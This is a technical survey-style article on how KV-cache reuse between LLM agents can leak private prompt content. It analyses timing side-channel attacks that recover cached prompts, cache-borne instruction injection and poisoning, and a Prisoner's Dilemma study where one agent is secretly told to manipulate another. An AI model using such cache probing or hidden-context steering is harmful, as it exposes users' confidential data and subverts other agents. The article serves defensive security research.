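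Tests of disclosure are easy to understand but can miss a lot of leakage. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a secret code, let the code's own keys and values drop out of the cache, and checked which of four possible codes each model rated most likely. Soon after the drop, Muse Glimmer 30B was right every time, Mistral 7B 97 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 82 percent. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was right 32 percent of the time, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. DeLise and Cromelin caution that a model's failure to retrieve the code doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the cache may hold it in a form that the model can't use for that question.

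Influence is easy to overstate, because a receiver may react to the presence of a message rather than its content. The 2019 definition of positive listening compares behavior with a message to behavior with a string of zeros, so an agent that would be distracted by any message can meet it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) measured this effect in agents that pass cache entries to one another. With Qwen3-4B on 60 competition mathematics problems, receiving a message raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. Accuracy still rose by 8.3 points when they substituted messages from other problems. The sample is small, but a change in the receiver's behavior clearly need not come from the message's content.

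The corresponding test for leakage would keep Alice's words the same but replace their encoding with one the model computed under a different secret. If Bob's replies change systematically, the secret has influenced them.

### Leakage and blockage

Cache reuse also causes the opposite problem, *information blockage*, in which an encoding lacks context that the receiver's own encoding would have included. When Bob encodes Alice's message himself, the model attends to his instructions and plan, but Alice's stored encoding reflects neither. If Bob reuses her encoding, he can still attend to his plan directly, but he doesn't have an encoding of her message that already takes the plan into account.

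Bai and Eisner discuss blockage mainly for messages that the model encodes independently and then reads together in a later call. For example, if two agents write halves of a story in parallel, neither half's encoding reflects the other. They note that blockage can be useful because it removes unwanted effects of message order. Blockage can also do serious damage, but Bob learns nothing about Alice's secret from it.

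A single handoff can have both faults:

| Encoding of Alice's message that Bob uses | Reflects Alice's private text | Reflects Bob's private text | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own, under text handoff | No | Yes | None |
| A clean encoding of the message by itself | No | No | Blockage |
| Alice's stored encoding | Yes | No | Leakage and blockage |

This complicates the most natural experiment, which is to run a workflow with text handoff, run it again with cache reuse, and attribute the difference to leakage. The difference also includes blockage and any confusion caused by giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training. Comparing Alice's stored encoding with a clean encoding of the same words is fairer, because both lack Bob's context. Ikeda and colleagues' surname test came close to this by comparing document encodings computed with and without the name.

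### Hard cases

**A message that states the secret.** If Alice writes "My client will take $7,000", the leak about the price is zero because the encoding can't reveal anything about it that the text doesn't. Handing off the text alone would have told Bob just as much, so the fix is to change what Alice writes. The encoding can still leak other private information that the message may not reveal, such as her reasons for selling.

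The same reasoning applies to *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, in which one agent serves two clients with opposing goals in a single conversation. The agent departed from the current client's goal in 22 percent of the decisions tested, which is a failure of confidentiality. However, both goals were in text that the agent could see, and that text determined everything in its cache. The agent also sometimes chose the other client's option when it processed the whole conversation again from text. By the definition used here, there was no leak through the encoding.

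Cache reuse can leak the most when an agent bluffs. Bai and Eisner, for example, told the Alice who must always defect to manipulate Bob into cooperating. If she lies well, her words reveal little about her orders and I(S; T) is close to zero, so almost all the information about them is left for the encoding to leak.

**A secret that changes only the style.** Suppose Alice's instructions tell her to write short sentences if her client is desperate to sell. Her style is part of T, so whatever Bob could infer from it belongs to the text term, even though nobody meant to reveal it. This is the hardest case for the formula because I(S; C | T) would be zero if the style fully revealed her instructions, yet Bob might miss the clue in the words and easily find it in an encoding that the model computed with those instructions in its context. The usable version of the measure handles this better because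 it would register a leak if the conditioned encoding made the instruction easier to read than a clean encoding of the same sentences.

Three agents who solve a mathematics problem together may have no reason to hide their working from one another. I(S; C | T) can be as large for them as for Alice and Bob, and Bai and Eisner note that the extra information may be harmless or even helpful. In *MEMENTO*, recomputing the summaries' encodings without the hidden reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition from 66.1 to 50.8 percent, even though the summaries' wording was identical. The formula measures only the flow of information. Whether anyone should object to that flow depends on whether the developer meant to keep S from the receiver, which is why the definition of leakage refers to private context. If the developer later adds a fourth agent that shouldn't see the working,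 the same encodings become a leak.

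## Which kinds of cache reuse leak and which do not

In the car sale, whether Bob can learn anything about Alice's client's lowest price from a stored encoding depends on what the model could attend to when it computed that encoding, and on whether Bob receives the entries for Alice's private tokens along with those for her message. Existing systems fall into four groups on these two points. Two of the groups don't leak private content, and one of those two is the only group in wide use.

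### Exact-prefix reuse

Prefix caching requires an exact match, so if Bob gets a cached prefix, every word that shaped it is already in his own prompt. He receives only what he would have computed himself, so nothing leaks. He could not get the encoding of Alice's private instructions unless he already had the instructions. If the developer put the same public ground rules at the top of both prompts, the two agents could safely share the encoding of those rules.

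OpenAI turns on prefix caching by default for supported models. Claude Code also manages it automatically, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

Response times can leak information about cached prompts. A cache hit skips most of the prefill, so a fast first token suggests that someone has recently sent the same text. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this *timing side channel*. The attacker has a language model propose likely prompts, sends each one to the shared server and measures the time to first token. When a hit confirms a guess, the attacker extends it until they recover the whole prompt or a missing detail, such as a name.

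In the car sale, Bob's client might be able to send prompts to the same server. If he also knew the template of Alice's instructions, he could fill in $7,000, then $7,500, and so on, and watch for a fast reply. Bob's model could not carry out this attack because it cannot observe its own prefill time.

Researchers studied this attack in 2024 and 2025. According to Pennas and colleagues, *InputSnatch* and *Auditing Prompt Caching* recommended that servers stop sharing caches between users. Carlini and Nasr proposed adding noise to response times so that cache hits and misses look alike. The public register of security vulnerabilities also added an entry in 2025 for the problem in the open-source server vLLM (CVE-2025-46570).

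Measurements by Pennas and colleagues show that the timing signal isn't always readable. The timing gap between cache hits and misses grew with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model. It was negligible for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and it vanished on a busy server because queueing delays swamped it. To estimate what an attacker might gain, they searched four collections of prompts for personal information and found some in 19 to 76 percent of the prompts. They then used a small language model to make the attacker's guesses, and it recovered hidden details in 23 to 53 percent of the cases with such information. That test assumed a readable timing signal, so an attacker would learn less from a busy server, though a stronger model might guess better.

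Giving each user a separate cache closes the channel between users, but the server must encode common text again for each user. Pennas and colleagues propose CacheSolidarity, which lets users share entries until a second user hits one. It then flags that entry and stops other users from reusing what the owner wrote after it. Compared with separate caches, this allowed up to 70 percent more reuse and cut latency by up to 30 percent. CacheSolidarity doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is right, which happened for about 3 percent of prompts in their data. But a first guess about Alice's client would be right a quarter of the time, because there are only four possible prices.

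The large providers rely on isolation. In 2026 the boundaries are as follows:

- OpenAI does not share caches between organizations or across processing regions.
- Anthropic separates organizations everywhere. On its own API, its AWS platform and Microsoft Foundry, it also separates workspaces within an organization. For Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic gives the boundary as the organization, while Google gives it as the project.
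- Microsoft does not share caches between Azure subscriptions.
- vLLM has no isolation by default. Since the 2025 disclosure, it has offered an optional *salt*, an extra value that must match before a request can hit a cached entry.

These rules mostly protect companies from one another. If one company runs both Alice and Bob under a single account, it may have to separate them itself, for example with different workspaces on Anthropic's API or different cache keys on OpenAI's. OpenAI says that separate keys help prevent "cache-hit probing" between a developer's own customers. Adding noise to response times would do little against someone inside the company with direct API access, because both APIs report how many input tokens came from the cache.

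Both providers also set a minimum length for cached prefixes, 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and 512 on Anthropic's. On these models, entries end only at set points in the prompt, so an attacker can't confirm a guess word by word. An attacker could still easily test guesses for one unknown price in a long, known template.

### Text encoded on its own

Prefix caching doesn't help when the same document appears at different places in different prompts. One solution is to encode the document by itself and insert that encoding wherever a prompt needs it. Ye and colleagues describe Prompt Cache, a 2024 system that computes encodings in advance for reusable segments, which the developer marks in a special markup language. *RelayCaching* reports that Block-Attention (2025) reuses the encodings of static documents and relies on fine-tuning.

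In the car sale, this method would encode "My client is asking $9,000" without Alice's prompt. This produces the clean encoding, so Bob suffers information blockage instead of gaining an unfair advantage.

Alice writes her message during the negotiation, so the system can't encode it in advance. It would have to run an extra prefill after she finishes, which saves little or nothing with only two agents. With M agents, all M − 1 readers could reuse one clean encoding.

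How much blockage reduces accuracy is hard to determine. With Mistral-7B, the RelayCaching team found that the value vectors of text encoded alone differ substantially in length from those of a full prefill. CacheBlend, another system for precomputed encodings, tries to limit this error by recomputing the tokens that deviate most. Ye and colleagues and the RelayCaching team both tested it on agents' messages rather than the static documents it targets, and both saw accuracy fall on grade-school math. Their programming results differ widely. On the same benchmark, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using CacheBlend solved 21 to 33 percent of the problems in one team's tests and 83 to 86 percent in the other's. Differences in implementation seem more likely than blockage itself to explain this gap.

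The protection against leakage holds only if nothing private comes before the text when the model encodes it. In Ikeda and colleagues' surname test, the user's name came before the documents, so the protection didn't apply.

### Messages reused under a new prefix

Prompt Choreography avoids the extra prefill by giving Bob Alice's own encoding of her message, which has both faults, leakage and blockage.

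Direct reuse can also greatly reduce accuracy. In RelayCaching's tests with two Llama agents, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 86.0 percent with ordinary prefill to 40.3 percent when the second agent reused the first one's encodings without repair. In the programming tests, which used the Qwen model, reuse without repair made almost no difference.

KVCOMM and RelayCaching both repair the encoding to bring it closer to the one Bob would have computed. A perfect repair would also remove the leak, because Bob's own encoding contains nothing from Alice's prompt. The two systems approximate that encoding differently, so they leave different traces of Alice's prompt.

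**KVCOMM estimates a correction from stored examples.** For some earlier messages, it keeps a base encoding and the difference between that and the encoding the receiver obtained by ordinary prefill. When Alice writes a new message, KVCOMM compares its token embeddings with those of the stored messages. If it finds a good enough match among examples that are long enough, it skips Bob's prefill and estimates his encoding as

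Ĉ = C + Σₙ wₙ Δₙ

Here C is the base encoding of the new message, with its keys already rotated, and Δₙ is the stored difference for example n. The weights wₙ sum to one and favor the examples closest to the new message. If no stored example matches well, Bob prefills the text as usual and the system stores the result as a new example. In the main tests, each pool held at most 20 examples.

The estimates are accurate enough for ordinary work. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, four agents scored 68.0 percent with KVCOMM, the same as with ordinary prefill. When Ye and colleagues' only correction was to rotate the keys, the agents scored 43.1 percent.

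Whether KVCOMM leaks depends on its base encoding, C, which Ye and colleagues describe as "computed independently without external contexts". A base like that would never contain Alice's current secret. For messages that agents write, however, their algorithm stores the cache from decoding, which the model computed with Alice's whole prompt in its context.

With such a base, the correction can't hide her client's price. The weights depend on the words of the message, and the differences come from past messages. For a given message and a given set of examples, the correction is therefore the same whether the price is $7,000 or $8,500. If D is the correction, and C₁ and C₂ are the base encodings under the two prices, then

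(C₁ + D) − (C₂ + D) = C₁ − C₂

The correction moves both encodings by the same amount, so the distance between them does not change. Anyone who knew D could tell them apart just as well as before.

In the two-layer game, the public token's second-layer value was +0.2 if Alice had orders to cooperate and −0.2 if she had orders to defect, while Bob's own encoding would have given 0. Suppose the only stored example comes from a game where she had orders to cooperate, so the stored difference is −0.2. After correction, the value is 0 if she has the same orders again and −0.4 if she now has orders to defect. With the same weights and multiplier as before, Bob cooperates with probability 0.50 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. Without the correction, the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.40, so the correction only narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.19.

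KVCOMM can remove any effect of Alice's prompt that is the same every time, such as the effect of a fixed role description. But Bob couldn't learn anything about the secret from that effect anyway, because it doesn't vary with the secret.

The stored differences also create a risk because each one reflects the private text in the agents' prompts when the system recorded it. If a developer kept the same pool from one client to the next, Bob's estimated encodings could carry traces of an earlier client's price. This follows from the formula, but the formula does not determine whether the traces would be strong enough to matter.

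**RelayCaching recomputes selected parts.** Its designers compared encodings from decoding with those from a full prefill in the receiver's context. The values differed most in the middle layers, and only a small number of tokens differed by much. The system therefore profiles each model once, on sample data, to find a range of middle layers worth repairing. At each handoff it works as follows:

1. Below that range, Bob uses Alice's keys and values, with the keys rotated.
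2. At the start of the range, the system loads the token states that it saved while Alice was writing. It recomputes every token of the message from there for the first few layers, now with Bob's context in view.
3. It then selects the tokens whose values have changed most, those that received the most attention during Alice's decoding, and the last ten. For the rest of the range, it recomputes only these.
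4. Above the range, Bob uses Alice's keys and values again.

In the two-agent math test, this brought accuracy back to 84.8 percent, close to the 86.0 percent of ordinary prefill. It still reused about 85 percent of the keys and values, which retain any information they contained from Alice's private prompt.

The recomputed entries also retain some of Alice's context. The system computes them from states saved during her run, when the message's tokens had already attended to her private prompt in every layer below that point. The selected tokens also attend to other tokens in the message whose entries the system has not recomputed. Only an ordinary prefill of the whole message would remove all of Alice's context.

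Partial recomputation probably reduces the leak, because it targets the tokens whose cached entries differ most from what Bob would have computed, and some of that difference comes from Alice's prompt. But the reported results cover only accuracy, speed and the share of the cache reused, so they don't show how much the leak shrinks.

The same is true of KVCOMM. In both sets of accuracy tests, the agents work together on math, programming and exam questions, and no agent has information that must be kept from the others. High accuracy on these tests is weak evidence that private information would stay private, because a difference too small to change a math answer could still be enough to distinguish two prices.

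### Whole-cache handoff

Other systems pass on a cache because of the extra information in it. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how agents can communicate through internal vectors, distinguishes such messages from caches that agents reuse only to save computation. The argument for these messages is that the sender's internal state can preserve its uncertainty and the alternatives it considered, which a short text may omit. In the car sale, Alice should keep that kind of information from Bob.

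Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, build multi-agent systems from three reusable parts: one for review, one for voting, and one for planning and execution. Within each part, the agents communicate through their caches. At every layer, the receiver's cache becomes

K = [K_Bob ; K_Alice]

V = [V_Bob ; V_Alice]

where the semicolon means that one block follows the other. Bob's block holds his system prompt. Alice's holds everything she has processed, including her system prompt, the user's query and her own output. The program rotates her keys so that they follow his.

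Applied to the car sale, this would let Bob's tokens attend directly to the tokens that state her client's lowest price. He wouldn't have to rely on faint traces in the words "My client is asking $9,000". Jin and colleagues in fact design for this kind of access. They assume that generating text from the sender's cache is approximately equivalent to generating it from the sender's full text:

p(y | Alice's cache, Bob's prompt) ≈ p(y | Alice's full text, Bob's prompt)

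To the extent that this holds, giving one agent's cache to another is like pasting the first agent's private prompt into the second's. That is fine for agents that check one another's math, but it is a serious problem for negotiating agents, which need to keep their prompts private from each other.

In one of their experiments, they inserted an instruction to answer in Chinese into long texts from 351 question-answering problems. When the instruction was in the middle of the text, Qwen3-8B followed it 73.3 percent of the time with cache communication and 15.6 percent with natural-language communication. The instruction wasn't secret, so this didn't test leakage, but a private instruction in Alice's prompt would reach Bob by the same route.

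In *LatentMAS* (2025), agents reason in internal vectors instead of writing out each step, and they pass their caches along a sequence. According to Liu, the system places the sender's keys and values before the receiver's own. If these include the sender's prompt, the receiver can attend to that prompt directly. A leak is also harder to notice because the developer has no written message to inspect. The LCGuard team measured leakage in LatentMAS.

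The effect of LatentMAS on accuracy varies a good deal between models. In Jin and colleagues' comparison with a single agent, it raised average accuracy by about 9 percentage points with Qwen3-8B but lowered accuracy by 10 points with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) lets Alice and Bob run on different models. It projects the keys and values of one model's prompt into the other model, and a trained component merges them with the receiver's own. Bob would therefore get a translated version of Alice's entries. The translation might lose some details, but it is trained to preserve what is useful to the receiver, and a rival's lowest price would be very useful to Bob. A developer could prevent this leak by having the sending model encode only text that Bob may see.

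A developer could also delete the entries for Alice's private tokens from any of these caches before the handoff. The remaining entries would still carry traces of the deleted text, as they do when a message's cache is reused under a new prefix. Liu lists privacy leakage among the field's open problems and prefers natural language for communication between organizations.

Developers can't build any of the last three designs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's API, because both providers' caches accept only exact prefix matches. Those designs need access to the model's internals, which usually means running an open-weight model.

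| Kind of reuse | What the system stores | What Bob can reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prefix | The encoding of text that also begins Bob's prompt | No new content, but a hit can reveal that someone sent the same text | In production at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in vLLM |
| Text encoded alone (Prompt Cache, Block-Attention) | A clean encoding of a document or message | Nothing beyond the words; he suffers blockage | Research prototypes |
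| Message under a new prefix (Prompt Choreography, KVCOMM, RelayCaching) | Alice's own encoding of her message, which some systems partly correct | Traces of her private prompt | Research prototypes |
| Whole cache (LatentMAS, Agent Primitives, Cache-to-Cache) | The encoding of Alice's context, which may include her private prompt | The private tokens' own entries, or a translation of them | Research prototypes |

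## The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment

Traces of Alice's private prompt in a reused message would do little harm if they didn't change how Bob acted. Bai and Eisner ran the most direct test of whether they do. Alice and Bob, both running on Llama 3.1 8B, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Alice sometimes had secret instructions. Bob encoded Alice's messages himself in one set of games and reused her encodings in a matching set.

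### The game and Alice's orders

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They score points as follows:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 each | Alice 0, Bob 5 |
| Alice defects | Alice 5, Bob 0 | 1 each |

Bob always scores more by defecting. He gets 5 points instead of 3 if Alice cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. The same is true for Alice. But each does better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, so they have a reason to make a deal, even though each would score more by breaking it.

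Each game had three stages:

1. Each agent read a system prompt with its name and the rules, then wrote a private plan. Its instructions promised that the other player would not see the plan.
2. The agents talked openly for two rounds. Alice spoke first in half of the games and Bob in the other half.
3. Each agent privately reflected on the conversation and made its decision.

Alice's system prompt had three versions. The first gave her only the rules. The second also ordered her to cooperate whatever Bob said or did, while building trust and persuading him to cooperate too. The third ordered her to defect whatever he said or did, while trying to manipulate him into cooperating. Under both orders, her aim in the conversation was to get Bob to cooperate.

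With cache reuse, private text could leak in both directions, because Alice also reused Bob's encodings.

### Matching the games in pairs

Plans vary a lot from one run to the next, and a suspicious plan could make Bob defect regardless of how he read Alice's messages. Bai and Eisner therefore ran the games in pairs. The first game in each pair used text handoff. The second used cache reuse, with both agents' system prompts and plans copied from the first. The two games could diverge from the first public message onward.

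They used 500 games for evaluation and kept another 500 for fine-tuning. The results in this section are for the model as released, before any fine-tuning.

| Alice's orders | Bob cooperates, text handoff | Bob cooperates, cache reuse | Drop in points | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 63.9% | 14.4 | 9.6 to 20.7 |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | 9.5 | 4.2 to 14.2 |
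| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | 26.1 | 18.9 to 30.9 |

Bob cooperated less with cache reuse in all three conditions, and none of the intervals includes zero. When Alice had orders to defect, this lowered her average score from about 3.9 to 2.9 points per game, because she scores 5 when Bob cooperates and 1 when he doesn't.

The pairing seems to have added little precision, presumably because the conversations soon diverged. The usual formula for 500 unpaired games gives intervals about as wide as these. With exactly 500 games, every rate would be a multiple of 0.2 percent, but four of the six are not. Some games are probably missing, perhaps because the model gave no readable decision.

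### Why cooperation fell in every condition

Bob trusted Alice less when she had orders to cooperate. If he had simply picked up her orders, he might have been expected to trust her more, so at least part of the drop must have another cause.

Bai and Eisner suggest that the cause is Alice's planning. Sensible planning for this game includes considering defection, and they speculate that a "friendly helpful Bob" becomes more self-interested when he sees that Alice is considering it. That would still leak her private plan, but not her orders.

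The model may also have handled the encodings badly because it had never seen anything like them in training. Other experiments by Bai and Eisner show that a model can mishandle such encodings even when there is no secret to leak. In one, they told the same Llama model to answer two trivia questions. It got both right 56.4 percent of the time when it encoded the questions together, but only 0.4 percent of the time when it encoded them separately, because it answered only one of them. On competition mathematics, where the agents shared a goal, cache reuse lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points.

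Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar effect on choices. In their main tests, an even smaller Llama model acted as a judge and picked the best of four candidate answers. They kept the candidates' texts identical and changed only how the judge obtained the encodings. With direct reuse, the judge made the same choice as with ordinary prefill in only 20 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the task and the order of the candidates. Random picks would match in about 25 percent of cases. Liang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to blockage, meaning that the reused encodings of later candidates contained too little information about earlier ones.

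Confusion of this kind would make some of Bob's choices random, which would lower his cooperation rate toward 50 percent. That fits the direction of all three drops, but their sizes are hard to explain this way. Reuse would have had to randomize about a quarter of his choices when Alice had orders to cooperate, half when she had no orders, and all of them when she had orders to defect. Confusion may account for much of the general drop, but it doesn't explain why reuse had so much more effect when Alice had orders to defect.

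### How much of the drop depends on the orders

Unfamiliar encodings and blockage affect Bob whatever Alice's orders are. If they lower his cooperation by the same amount each time, subtracting one drop from another removes their effect:

26.1 − 9.5 = 16.6 points

With text handoff, Bob cooperated 14.9 percentage points more often when Alice had orders to cooperate than when she had orders to defect. With cache reuse, the gap was 31.5 points, or 16.6 points larger. If the games under different orders are independent, the 95 percent interval for this increase runs from about 9 to 24 points.

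Someone who saw only Bob's decision, and knew that Alice was equally likely to have either order, could guess her order correctly 57 percent of the time with text handoff and 66 percent of the time with cache reuse.

Nearly all of this seems to come from the orders to defect. These orders made the drop 11.7 points larger than in games without orders (interval about 4 to 20). Orders to cooperate made it 4.9 points smaller, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

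The subtraction may also overstate the effect of Alice's orders. In the earlier two-layer example, Bob's probability of cooperating depended on a logit, and a fixed shift in a logit changes the probability most when the probability starts near 50 percent. With text handoff, Bob's cooperation rate was closest to 50 percent when Alice had orders to defect, so a general shift toward defection would have lowered the rate most in that condition anyway.

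Comparing odds corrects for this, because adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Without orders, Bob's odds of cooperating fell from 3.6 to 1 down to 1.8 to 1. With orders to cooperate, they fell from 7.1 to 1 down to 3.6 to 1. The odds fell by about half in both cases, so the orders to cooperate made no difference to the proportional drop. With orders to defect, the odds fell to a third of their original value, from 2.7 to 1 down to 0.9 to 1.

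If reuse had halved the odds of cooperation in those games too, Bob would have cooperated in about 57 percent of them, but he cooperated in 46.7 percent. The secret orders could account for the remaining difference of roughly 10 points. Measured in odds, this extra drop barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that Bob's behavior depended on the orders is therefore good, but weaker than the full 26-point drop suggests.

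Even those 10 to 17 points may not all be due to information leaked through the encodings. The copied prompts and plans were the same in both games of a pair, but the public words could differ. Alice was also reading Bob's encodings, and if they made her worse at lying, he could have inferred her intentions from what she wrote. The stricter test described earlier would rule this out because it holds the words fixed and changes only the secret.

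### Leaking only the prompt or only the plan

Bai and Eisner also tried to find out which part of Alice's private text mattered. They re-encoded her messages so that the message tokens attended to either her system prompt or her plan, but not both. Bob then read these encodings.

When only the system prompt could leak, adding the order to cooperate made Bob somewhat more likely to cooperate, and adding the order to defect made him far more likely to defect. The same pattern appeared when only the plan could leak, which is unsurprising because Alice wrote the plan after reading her orders, and it usually contains them in some form.

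Except when Alice was told to defect, leaking her plan lowered Bob's cooperation more than leaking her system prompt did. Both leaks gave Bob encodings unlike any he had seen in training, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't easily explain the difference. The difference is consistent with the idea that a plan discussing defection makes Bob warier than a plain statement of the rules does. Bai and Eisner say only that the results "weakly support" their explanation.

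The experiment lacks a condition in which Alice's messages attend to neither her prompt nor her plan. Bob would then read encodings with no leak, but still with blockage and unfamiliarity. If his cooperation still fell by about 10 points, the general drop would have little to do with her private text. If it returned to the level of text handoff, leakage would account for nearly all of the drop.

### What Bob predicted

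In a further test of 100 games, Bai and Eisner asked Bob after the conversation to predict what Alice would do. They also recorded how often he defected after each prediction, and adding those figures gives his total rate of defection:

| Alice's orders | How Bob read her messages | He predicted cooperation | His prediction was right | He defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text handoff | 84% | 80% | 19% |
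| None | Cache reuse | 76% | 79% | 23% |
| Always cooperate | Text handoff | 96% | 98% | 17% |
| Always cooperate | Cache reuse | 88% | 89% | 19% |
| Always defect | Text handoff | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Always defect | Cache reuse | 55% | 45% | 59% |

(One row contains a slip. Alice cooperated in every text-handoff game in which she had orders to, so Bob can't have predicted cooperation 96 percent of the time and been right 98 percent of the time. The difference is too small to matter.)

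The change in Bob's predictions could mean that he discovered Alice's orders to defect, or that he became more suspicious of everyone. When Alice had orders to defect, his accuracy rose from 30 to 45 percent. She almost always defected in that case, so his accuracy measures how often he predicted defection. He also predicted defection more often when she had orders to cooperate, and there his accuracy fell from 98 to 89 percent.

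A better measure of whether Bob could tell the two Alices apart is how much more often he predicted cooperation from the one ordered to cooperate. The gap was 26 percentage points with text handoff and 33 with cache reuse. Assuming 100 games for each version of the orders, the margin of error on that 7-point increase is about 15 points. This agrees with Bai and Eisner, who found no evidence that Bob discerned Alice's strategy, but the sample is too small to rule out that he did to some extent.

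Bob's decisions are more revealing than his predictions. When Alice had secret orders to defect, he defected in 59 percent of games, up from 30 percent. In the other two conditions, his defection rate rose by only 2 and 4 points. The general drop in cooperation seen in the main experiment nearly disappeared, but the effect of the orders to defect remained. Making a prediction first may have changed how Bob decided, and 100 games is a small sample, but the result is further evidence that the secret orders affected his decisions.

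### How behavior can change without a correct prediction

The figures for the Alice with orders to defect show that little of the change her orders cause in Bob's choice comes through his beliefs. The obvious explanation was that he predicts she will defect and protects himself.

With text handoff, Bob defected in 17 of the 70 games in which he predicted that the other player would cooperate, and in 13 of the 30 in which he predicted that she would defect. With cache reuse, he defected in 27 of 55 and 32 of 45, so he became much more likely to defect after either prediction. His overall defection rate rose from 30 to 59 percent. It would have risen to only about 33 percent if his predictions had changed but he had acted on them as before.

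The structure of the game helps to explain this. Bob gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever Alice does, so he has a reason to defect even without knowing her plans. A slight shift from friendliness toward self-interest is enough to make him defect.

Bob may also have taken Alice's order as an order to himself. Her system prompt included the sentence "You must ALWAYS choose to DEFECT", and a trace of that sentence need not identify who "you" is. The trace could push Bob toward defecting without giving him any information about Alice. When Jin and colleagues passed on whole caches, the receiver similarly followed an instruction in the sender's context. Or the trace might only make Bob more likely to write the word "defect". Bai and Eisner used the same word in Alice's orders and in Bob's decision, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

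Models can be sensitive to superficial features such as the names of the moves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models favored particular letters when the moves were named with letters. Adding the model's beliefs about its opponent to the prompt greatly reduced this bias.

There is also direct evidence that a model's prediction and its choice can be separate computations. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tested a model called Jev on small one-shot games. When asked separately, Jev correctly predicted its opponent's move 90 percent of the time. But it chose its own move correctly in only 32 percent of the cases where its prediction was right, and in 35 percent of those where it was wrong. When the prompt included the right prediction, nearly all its choices were correct. Jev made good predictions but didn't use them, and Bob's choices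 changed for reasons that had little to do with his predictions, so asking either agent what it believes is a poor way to find out what is influencing it.

### Whether newer models would behave the same way

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the game on a newer one. Bai and Eisner added tests of Qwen3 models to their paper, but only on mathematics. Cache reuse changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by between −7 and +2 points. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy in all three workflows, by 6 to 11 points, without any fine-tuning. These results suggest that the general drop in cooperation may not carry over to newer models. A model that can use unfamiliar encodings this well might show less of the general disturbance, which would make any effect of Alice's orders easier to see.

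Other studies suggest that the leak itself also occurs in models other than Llama. In the surname test by Ikeda and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger and newer model, reproduced some hidden names from a document's encoding. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) shows that hidden earlier text can steer later answers toward its specific content when the visible text is held fixed. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Neither study involved two agents with opposed interests.

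*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) comes closer to a test between agents and includes a control that the game lacks. The sender reads four made-up pairings of names and code words, and the receiver has to say which name goes with a given word. With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache built from irrelevant pairings, it was right about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When Cheng and colleagues swapped in the cache from a different question, about 64 percent of the answers matched that question's pairings, so the receiver was clearly using the cache's content. Four other models, from three families in all, also did far better with the right cache.

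This effect is much stronger than Bob's, but the leak was easier to exploit. The sender handed over its whole cache, including the entries for the private pairings, whereas Bob could attend only to Alice's public messages. The result shows that current models can use information in a cache they receive, but not how much they can extract from the traces in a message.

The same study also shows why the control matters. On a set of medical questions that the receiver could answer alone, replacing the sender's cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with the cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver's accuracy therefore depended on having a normal-looking cache, but hardly on which one. If the game had included only the condition without orders, the same explanation could have accounted for its similar drop of 14.4 points. The evidence that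 the orders leaked comes from comparing the conditions.

The size of the effect will also depend on how cooperative a model is to begin with. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. GPT-5 Nano reasoned that defection scores higher whatever the other player does. A Bob who reasons that way can hardly cooperate less after reading Alice's encodings, even if they contain her orders in full. A repeat of the experiment on such a model could therefore find no drop in cooperation whether or not the cache leaks.

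## Hidden reasoning and deleted text that persist in a cache

In the Prisoner's Dilemma games, the agents' words could change along with the encodings, so the words may have caused part of the effect on Bob. Experiments on a single model can avoid this problem. The researcher lets the model process a text, then hides or deletes part of it without changing the remaining words. If the missing part still affects the output, it does so through the cache.

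In most of these experiments the model reads its own cache, whereas Bob reads Alice's. The attention formula is the same whichever agent's call produced the stored keys and values. If Alice and Bob run on the same model, they also share all the learned matrices. Only the queries differ, because the states of Bob's tokens reflect his own instructions and plan. Evidence about what an encoding holds therefore applies directly to Alice's messages, although evidence about how a model uses that encoding is less certain to apply to Bob.

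Tests by Cheng and colleagues with made-up names and code words suggest that a second agent may lose little information when it gets facts from the sender's cache instead of from text in its own prompt. Qwen3-8B did equally well both ways. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored about 85 percent from the cache and nearly 100 percent from the text.

### Rejected steps that stay in the cache

Many agent programs let a developer or user reject a step the agent has taken. The program then removes the step from the transcript and carries on. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested what happens if the program removes the step but keeps the old cache to save time.

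Zhang and Yang's agent had to deliver a confidential file, and its system prompt named "finance-desk" as the approved recipient. In a step that the program later rejected, the model read text naming a different recipient, "red-canary". The program deleted this step from the transcript and told the model to choose a recipient and deliver the file. They ran each case once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The final instruction had the same tokens both times.

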